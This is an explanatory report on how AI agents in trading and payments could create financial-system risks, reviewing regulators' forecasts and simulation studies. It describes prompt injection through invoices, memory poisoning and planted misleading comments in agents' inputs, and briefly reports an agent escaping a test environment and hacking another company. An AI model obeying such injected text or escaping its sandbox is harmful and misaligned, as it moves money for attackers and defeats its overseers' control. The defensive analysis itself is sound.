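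The International Monetary Fund has proposed separating an AI agent's decision to pay from the payment itself, to keep the agent's mistakes from moving money. The AI writes a payment instruction, a separate control checks it, and only then does the payment system carry it out. Suppose a forged email causes a company's agent to direct a $4,800 supplier payment to a new account. A control that holds a list of approved accounts rejects the instruction. The control works because the agent cannot change it, and Knight lacked such a barrier in 2012.

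But this design checks payments one at a time, so it protects the agent's owner better than it protects the financial system. The $15 billion of withdrawals in the bank run above would all pass, because each would go to the customer's own account at another bank, for an amount the customer had approved.

### Hijacked tools and weak cryptography

All of these dangers can arise without an attacker, but the FSB also listed ways to turn a firm's own AI against it. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that the AI will read. An agent that reads invoices might find an instruction to change a supplier's bank details and follow it as if it came from its employer. The attacker then exploits the agent's permissions without stealing a password. In what the FSB calls memory poisoning, attackers can plant false information in the data store an agent consults and so influence its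 behavior over time.

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in November. The theft followed months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool, according to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was Binance's own and was the only new element, since the other steps needed no AI.

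The FSB's June draft was a partial warning of this. It described how attackers could take over an agent, but not how a takeover might be part of a large theft that otherwise relied on deceiving people.

The theft is weaker evidence about stocks than its size suggests. Cryptocurrency transfers are usually final, and a thief needs no account at a regulated firm to receive them. American shares move between accounts at DTC, so a thief would need a member firm to receive them, and DTC's books would show which one. An attacker who hijacked an agent at a broker could still send false orders or payment instructions from inside the firm that would look genuine to everyone outside it.

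On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that unreleased models at each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery and also saw no immediate threat, according to The Record. Bloomingbit, citing the Financial Times, reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

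Financial firms use cryptography to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. An attacker could read settlement instructions if a weakness affected secrecy, or forge them if it affected proof of identity. The public does not know which, if either, is at risk. A depository could stop and correct forged transfers because it has its own record of who owned what. A blockchain has no central office that can do this, and a valid signature is enough to move the coins. Bitcoin's price fell sharply. The signed records meant to prove an agent's authority would also be at risk if the weakness turned out to affect signatures.

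The most certain consequence for settlement is that firms will replace equipment sooner. Both companies brought forward their own switch to the new standards to the first half of 2027, and the National Security Agency had already told the most sensitive American networks to speed up. Both ends of a connection must use the same method, so brokers, banks and clearing houses will have to coordinate, and hurried installations have gone badly before. On 30 November Anthropic published a separate attack on some related mathematical problems. A panel of cryptographers found that it does not break the new standards but expected the attack to improve, so firms would be wise to install systems that let them replace the method again.

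Breeden had called cyber attacks her most immediate concern in June, but she was thinking of software flaws. Suppliers can patch those, though attackers may study a patch and strike firms that have not installed it. A patch can also cause trouble itself, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024. A mathematical weakness requires firms to abandon the method itself. Breeden therefore did not predict the December discovery, although her advice to prepare for more "technology surprises" has proved sound.

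### How the forecasts score

| Forecaster and date | Mechanism | Size or time | Action so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, 2026 | An agent's error becomes a payment | None | Proposed a separate control |
| FSB, June | Agents make unauthorized or mistaken moves that staff cannot follow | None | Stronger but non-binding guidance in October |
| Breeden, June | Agents respond alike to one trigger | None | Simulations, and study of a market-wide switch |
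| Breeden, June | Attackers exploit software flaws before firms fix them | Months, by the agencies she quoted | Guidance to British firms in May |
| Bundesbank, September | Errors, manipulation, unclear liability and herding | None | Called for clear rules |
| Barr, November | Agents move deposits at the first sign of trouble | Minutes once a run starts, no date | Proposed safeguards |
| Korea's Financial Security Institute, November | Many agents pay at the same moment | None | Advised checks on each agent's identity and authority |

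All seven forecasts are dated and describe some mechanism, but only one specifies when to expect trouble. Just before Breeden's speech, the heads of five allied countries' cyber agencies said the timeline was months, not years. The current forecasts are much like the full warnings of the past, which also didn't specify when trouble would come. Breeden's and Barr's accounts of herding and bank runs are easier to test than the FSB's, because each specifies who would act, what would set them off and what would follow.

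The FSB's list is the hardest to grade because it covers nine kinds of risk, and the part on agents alone has seven headings, from data breaches to agents that collude with one another. If something goes wrong, one of the entries will probably look like a correct prediction. The list can still be useful to a bank checking its controls, which is what the FSB wrote it for.

Officials have moved faster than their predecessors did in the 1960s or the 1980s, but mostly by giving advice. The FSB asked in its June draft that people approve high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set amount, GMA Network reported. In July, an OpenAI agent shook policymakers when it escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In its final guidance in October, the FSB asked firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The Express Tribune's *Global financial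 watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reported that the FSB had also dropped its earlier suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees," because agents "do not reason like humans."

The FSB (2026) said in its June announcement that the practices set no international standard and were not written for the newest risks from the most advanced models. In January, members of Britain's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to possible serious harm, according to Computer Weekly.

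### Do existing rules already cover this?

Many in the industry think existing frameworks are largely enough. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade group for large banks and dealers, told the FSB in July that guidance should rest on principles and apply equally to all technologies. GFMA (2026) also asked officials not to turn the recommended practices into detailed rules, and welcomed the FSB's acknowledgment that avoiding AI also has risks. A bank without AI may catch less fraud, for example. Officials long took a similar position. According to Seers (2026), the Bank of England had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough, before Breeden said in June that payments and trading by agents had exposed possible gaps.

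The industry's case is strong for isolated mistakes by a single firm's agent. The market access rule covers a broker's orders whether a clerk, an old program or an AI agent wrote them. For decades, trading algorithms have also sold into falling markets, copied one another and shut down at the same time, and regulators have responded with circuit breakers and price limits. The FSB itself says not all of the risks are new.

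Those rules do less about many firms acting alike. Each portfolio insurer in 1987 could have stayed within its own limits while their combined selling overwhelmed the market. Firms won't fix this unprompted because, as Better Markets pointed out, most of the harm falls on others. Rules for brokers also don't cover a customer's agent that moves money out of a bank account. Rules that rely on a person's approval will weaken as agents multiply. Breeden told central bankers that expecting a person to check every action was "unlikely to be realistic." The FSB suggested that firms may need another AI to monitor their agents, but a monitor that uses the same model may make the same mistakes.

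The risk of herding depends largely on whether agents from different firms will behave alike. Barr's point about a few models with overlapping data suggests that they will. But firms give their agents different instructions and data, and agents that work with probabilities may respond differently to the same news each time. This variability would make herding less likely, but also make individual agents harder to test. The Bank of England is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

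## Ways to find system-wide risks before agents get authority

The Bank of England and its partners are building simulations, one of several ways to look for trouble before AI agents trade or make payments without approval. A firm can test an agent by itself, put it in a simulated market, or run it beside staff on live data. Regulators can ask many firms at once how they would respond to the same shock. Past harms suggest what each method is good for.

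| Method | What goes in | What comes out | A past harm it might have revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment on one agent | A model, its instructions and a set problem | Its choices, and how much they vary | The 2010 selling program that ignored prices |
| Simulated market | Many agents and a rule for setting prices | Price paths under different conditions | Portfolio insurers all selling at once in 1987 |
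| Exercise with real firms | One invented shock | Each firm's plan, and where plans conflict | The payment gridlock of October 1987 |
| Parallel running | Live data, fed to the old and new systems | Differences between their results | The botched computer conversions of the late 1960s |
| Staged authority and limits | Real orders or payments in small amounts | Small losses in place of large ones | Knight's runaway orders in 2012 |
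| Incident reports | Firms' accounts of errors and near misses | Patterns that one firm cannot see | Faulty trading programs before 2012 |

### One agent managing a bank's cash

Banks settle large payments through systems such as Fedwire one at a time and in full, so a bank needs cash at the moment it pays. Its cash manager has to hold enough to avoid delaying payments without leaving too much money idle, which is costly. Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, gave this job to OpenAI's o3 model in three invented situations and ran each one ten times.

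In the first situation, the agent had $10, two payments of $1 waiting, and a possible urgent payment of $10 in the next period. It held back both small payments in all ten runs. It still did so in every run when the chance of the urgent payment was only 0.5%, and in seven of ten runs when the chance was 0.1%. Replacing the word "urgent" or scaling the amounts up to a billion dollars made no difference.

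The second situation added a 90% chance of receiving $2. In nine runs, the agent sent a $1 payment and held back a $2 payment, a choice Aldasoro and Desai judged not fully optimal. In the third situation, it had to decide how much cash to set aside in advance at a cost of 1.5%. It chose $5 in eight runs and more in the others. Repeating key tests with GPT-5 gave consistent results.

In the third situation, the agent miscalculated its risk of running short. It put the risk at 0.00045, or about one in 2,200, by considering the case in which two expected receipts of $5 both failed to arrive. But it needed both receipts to cover a likely $10 payment, so losing either one would leave it short. Each receipt had a 1% chance of failing and the payment was 90% likely, so the true risk was about 1.8%, or 40 times higher. Setting aside $5 was still sensible, because setting aside another $5 would have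 cost 7.5 cents to prevent an expected loss of probably less than one cent. A bank that checked only the agent's decisions would therefore have missed the error.

Caution that looks prudent for one bank's agent could be harmful if a hundred banks' agents share it. Banks rely on payments from each other, so if all their agents hold back small payments because of a 0.5% chance of an urgent one, none of the banks receives the money it expected. Aldasoro and Desai acknowledged that such delays can build into gridlock and that they had tested only one agent. Danisman, Desai and colleagues (2026) have since studied several agents in *Strategic Interactions of AI Agents in Payment Systems*.

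Aldasoro and Desai also had an agent fill in an online form by itself. In some questions, a client who usually sent $1 million to $5 million suddenly ordered several transfers of $50 million. The agent tended to refer such cases to a person. This is useful evidence about fraud checks, but the test had none of the time pressure of a real payment system in trouble.

### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

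Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested the herding forecast with a game that researchers had run with human finance professionals in 2009. An asset is worth 50 unless news makes it worth 0 or 100. Each informed trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time, sees what others have done, and decides whether to buy, sell or wait. Traders herd when they trade with the majority regardless of their hint.

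Hansen and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve, ran the game with four language models: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. When traders could not be sure there had been any news, the human professionals followed their own hints in 51% of decisions and herded in about 6%. The AI agents followed their hints in 97% of decisions and never herded.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the agents often ignored useful information. In one round, four traders had bought, one had sold and one had waited, and the price had reached about 62. Claude chose to sell if its hint was bad, because it calculated a value of 30 from the hint alone. But the earlier purchases made the asset worth about 83 even with a bad hint, so it should have bought. Following the crowd was the profitable choice in 37% of the agents' decisions. When Hansen and Lee guided the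 agents to maximize profit, the agents herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95 in the game's currency. Trading firms have a strong incentive to give their agents the same guidance.

Profitable herding can move a price toward the right value sooner, so it isn't always harmful. Hansen and Lee also varied the label colors. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the agents followed their hints 98.5% of the time. When they swapped the colors, this fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the agents did the opposite of what the hint implied. Every firm that used those models would have the same weakness, and regulators would be unlikely to think of label color as a source of market risk.

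#### Similar errors in different models

The game tests whether agents copy one another, but agents can also act alike without copying if they make the same mistake. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 market situations and split each trade into two parts: the response to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and everything else, such as a response to a recent trend.

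If the second part differs randomly between agents, it cancels out in a large market. If it is similar, some of it remains however many agents there are. For *N* agents, the variance of the average is

(1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance for a single agent and ρ is the average correlation between two agents. The first term shrinks as agents join, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues measured σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. On those figures ten agents would have a variance of 0.0111 and a thousand agents 0.0100, so the other 990 agents would hardly help. If the agents were independent, a thousand of them would bring the variance down to 0.00002.

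The correlation was higher between more capable models. Two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies, which supports Better Markets' objection that watching for shared suppliers is not enough. The 21 pairs that Ross and colleagues compared all come from the same seven models, so the statistical evidence is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide.

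They then simulated markets in which the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Each market contained agents running the same model and some traders who bought and sold at random. As the AI share grew, prices followed the true value more closely, because the agents bought below that value and sold above it. Their agreement helped as long as they had good information.

The result reversed when every agent received eight comments per round claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market with only AI traders, prices missed the true value by five to seven times the baseline amount. Every order had pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were harmless, but with the misleading comments, only 42% of orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 54% from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% from Google's Gemini did. The comments also told the agents to trade on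 the lower value, so the test resembles a planted instruction more than an ordinary rumor. Even so, it shows how a forged news report could distort prices if many firms' agents read the same feed.

#### Markets with several kinds of agent

Real markets will contain many models at once. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) used another game designed for people, in which six traders forecast an asset's price for 50 periods. The game sets each period's price at their average forecast plus 3, divided by 1.05. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is the asset's true value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so a group that is too optimistic still sees a price close to its forecast.

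Some of the 15 models tested kept the price near 60 when they traded only with copies of themselves, while others produced bubbles much as people do. In mixed markets, the price could settle at the true value in one run and bubble repeatedly in the next, even with the same set of models. A minority of bubble-prone agents was sometimes enough to destabilize the market, because more advanced models began to follow the trend when others did. Following the trend could raise their own profits while making prices less stable.

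The finding qualifies that of *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), which reported that language models usually traded near the true value and varied less than people, even in mixed markets. A market of six traders with no outside news differs greatly from a stock exchange, but the disagreement is a reason not to approve a model just because it behaved well alone or in one run.

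Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a more realistic market with an order book and gave OpenAI's GPT-4o different roles, such as market maker or speculator. The agents followed their roles even when this lost them money. In one test with eight agents, the asset's true value was $28. When the price started at $14, it rose to about the right level within 15 rounds, but when it started at $56, it stayed far too high.

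Lopez-Lira concluded that the agents corrected underpricing better than overpricing. Part of the difference may come from the design. Two of the eight agents had instructions to believe that the asset was undervalued, and none had instructions to believe it was overvalued. The agents also couldn't sell borrowed shares, the usual way to bet against an overpriced stock. The safer conclusion is that agents can keep to their instructions while losing money, much as portfolio insurers kept to their formulas.

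### Programs that learn not to compete

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, looked for a less visible harm. They simulated traders who know an asset's true value and compete to profit from it. If the traders all trade aggressively, the price moves quickly to the true value and their profits are small. If they all hold back, they earn more at the expense of everyone else, but each is tempted to trade a little more than the others.

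The traders were programs using Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for each possible action in each situation. After every trade, the program updates the score. In the main experiments, the new score is 99% of the old one plus 1% of the latest result, which is the profit just made plus 95% of the best score available in the next situation. The program tries actions at random at first, then increasingly picks the one with the highest score.

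Two programs learned to trade gently without communicating, and they did so in two ways. One way arose when prices were a good guide to what the other program had done. Both programs traded gently until a large price move suggested that one of them had traded aggressively, and then both traded aggressively for a while. The threat of this punishment kept them trading gently the rest of the time.

When random trading by others obscured the price, the programs learned the same restraint by mistake. An aggressive trade that lost a lot through bad luck got a very low score, so the program rarely tried it again and the score was never corrected. A lucky aggressive trade got a high score, but the program repeated it often enough to correct the score. Dou and colleagues call this second route to restraint "artificial stupidity" and the first "artificial intelligence." Both made prices less accurate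 and made it harder for other investors to trade without moving prices.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word collusion, asking, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" The objection is fair as a point about blame, but it doesn't help investors who get worse prices. It also shows why regulators have difficulty, since antitrust cases usually depend on evidence of communication or shared intent.

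The result may not carry over to real markets. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds before their behavior stabilized, and the effect weakened as more traders joined. Firms could run that many rounds in the simulated markets where they already train trading programs, but a program trained alone in a simulator would not learn how its actual rivals behave. Language models also work differently from the programs in the study, which used a table of scores. If the harm did occur, it would be a small daily cost to ordinary investors, like the one from high-frequency trading.

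### How a simulated market reproduces a flash crash

In an agent-based model, a programmer writes rules for individual traders, lets them trade, and watches what happens to the price. The rules can be simple. Suppose a stock trades at $100, and the price drops by $1 for every 1,000 shares that find no ready buyer. Ten dealers will buy up to 300 shares each. Other investors have left stop-loss orders to sell 2,000 shares if the price reaches $98 and 4,000 more if it reaches $96.

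If a fund sells 3,000 shares, the dealers buy them all and the price stays at $100. If it sells 4,000, the price falls to $99. If it sells 5,000, the price reaches $98 and triggers the first stop-loss orders, which push it to $96. The remaining stop-loss orders then push it to $92. The fund's last 1,000 shares turned a 1% fall into an 8% fall. Adding bargain hunters who take a few minutes to arrive would produce the recovery.

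A full model simulates hundreds or thousands of traders with some randomness, and researchers run it many times. Its strength is that a crash follows from the other rules, so nobody has to write a rule for it. An exchange could have used such a model in 1986 to test what would happen if the share of funds using portfolio insurance quadrupled.

Reproducing a known crash is weak evidence that the model is right, because different rules can give the same price path. In another version of the example, nobody has stop-loss orders, but the dealers sell all 3,000 of their shares at $98, which takes the price to $95. Trend followers then sell another 3,000, and the price again ends at $92. Both models reproduce the crash, but a ban on stop-loss orders would prevent most of the fall in the first and none of it in the second.

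Predicting an event that a model was not fitted to is a much harder test than matching one it was fitted to. Kyle and Obizhaeva tested their formula this way on the 1929 and 1987 crashes, and the mixed results are more informative than a perfect fit to either crash would have been.

Using many events also helps. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) describes a model built on 66 Bitcoin flash crashes, using data recorded every tenth of a second. A language model helped set the behavior of four types of trader. In 500 runs, reducing borrowed money lowered the rate of crashes much more than reducing one-sided trading. That is consistent with the forced sales of October 2025, but the researchers claim causation only within the simulator.

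Small changes to the agents' instructions can also affect the results. In Vidler's simulations, trading stopped completely when the language model's instructions included even a slight reluctance to trade. It is therefore risky to trust any single simulated market. Firms should also check their agents' instructions for such reluctance, given how quickly buyers left the market on 6 May 2010.

### Asking many firms the same question

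Simulations rely on assumptions about how firms would behave, but the Bank of England asked firms directly in its system-wide exploratory scenario, which it began in 2023 and reported on in November 2024. About 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and clearing houses, worked through ten days of an invented market shock. The Bank then combined their answers so that firms could respond in a second round to what the others said they would do.

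Each firm's plan was reasonable if the others did what it expected, but the plans conflicted in two important ways. Some funds planned to raise cash by borrowing more against government bonds, while banks intended to lend less than the funds expected. Many investors also planned to sell sterling corporate bonds and too few planned to buy them, so that market nearly stopped working.

In early 1987, a similar exercise might have exposed the coming payment gridlock by comparing the clearing houses' margin rules with the banks' lending plans. The method's weakness is that people answer calmly and with time to think, so bankers might well have promised loans that they would hesitate to make in a crisis.

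AI agents could make such exercises more realistic, because a firm can run the actual agent through the scenario instead of predicting what its staff would do. The firm could repeat the run a hundred times to see how much the response varies, and the regulator could feed every agent the same false news. In January 2026 the members of Parliament who criticized the Bank of England for waiting also asked for AI-specific stress tests. The Bank's second system-wide exercise, launched in December 2025, concerns private equity and private credit.

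### Giving agents authority in stages

Aldasoro and Desai describe five levels of authority for an agent in a payment system. A tool gives alerts, an assistant recommends, and an operator carries out routine payments under fixed rules. An actor changes its strategy as conditions change, within limits that a manager sets. A full agent runs the whole process almost unsupervised. Their experiments mostly concern the assistant level.

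A bank could require evidence at each level of authority before moving an agent to the next. Between assistant and operator, the natural test is parallel running, in which the agent makes decisions on live data while staff still make the real ones. This would show how often the agent and staff disagree, and on what kinds of days. Brokers who dropped their old books in 1968 gave up this check.

Parallel running cannot show how others would respond to the agent, because the agent's orders never reach the market. Each portfolio insurer could have run its formula on paper through 1986 and found that it worked. The trial also covers only the conditions that occur while it runs, and its results go out of date if the supplier changes the model.

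Limits on size and speed contain problems the trial misses if they block orders automatically, which Knight's did not. But each limit covers only one firm. If 100 firms each let an agent sell up to $50 million of stock an hour, the agents can together sell $5 billion an hour without any firm breaking its limit. A regulator or an exchange has to add up the limits before they are raised, because no one else can see enough of them.

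Incident reports could supply part of a system-wide view. The Chicago Fed had found several runaway trading programs by 2010, and Knight and Citigroup each had a costly or alarming error before the one that made them notorious. Since January 2025, the European Union has required financial firms to report major technology incidents to their supervisors. Reports of AI incidents would be most useful if they named the model and version and listed the information the agent had received, because small errors at two firms may have the same cause.

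Regulators would start with little information. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on language-model traders, found no study that records coordination across firms in a live market. Nearly all the evidence comes from one firm's system or a simulation.

### Do halts calm markets or hasten selling?

The last safeguard is to halt trading. But investors who expect a halt may sell early and so trigger it, which economists call the magnet effect.

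On 27 October 1997, after the Dow had fallen 350 points, the circuit breakers adopted after the 1987 crash stopped American trading for the first time, for half an hour. When trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in less than half an hour, which closed the market for the day. It rose 337 points the next day, so a large part of the selling probably did not reflect the value of the companies.

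China's experience was worse. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in its main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended trading for the day. On 7 January the index fell 5% soon after the market opened, and it was down 7% within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

In March 2020, by contrast, American shares fell 7% on four days, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The market did not reach the next limit, 13%, on any of those days. The gap between limits may explain the difference. After a halt at 5%, investors in China were two points away from being locked in until the next day, while Americans had six points left before the next halt. Three episodes cannot settle the question, since nobody can observe what prices would have done without a halt, and the Federal Reserve was also taking emergency measures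 at the time.

AI agents could make the magnet effect stronger. An agent can calculate how close the price is to a limit and how long its own sale would take, and agents built on similar models may decide to sell at the same moment. Exchanges could test for this in a simulated market by running the same agents with a narrow gap between limits, with a wide gap, and with no halt.
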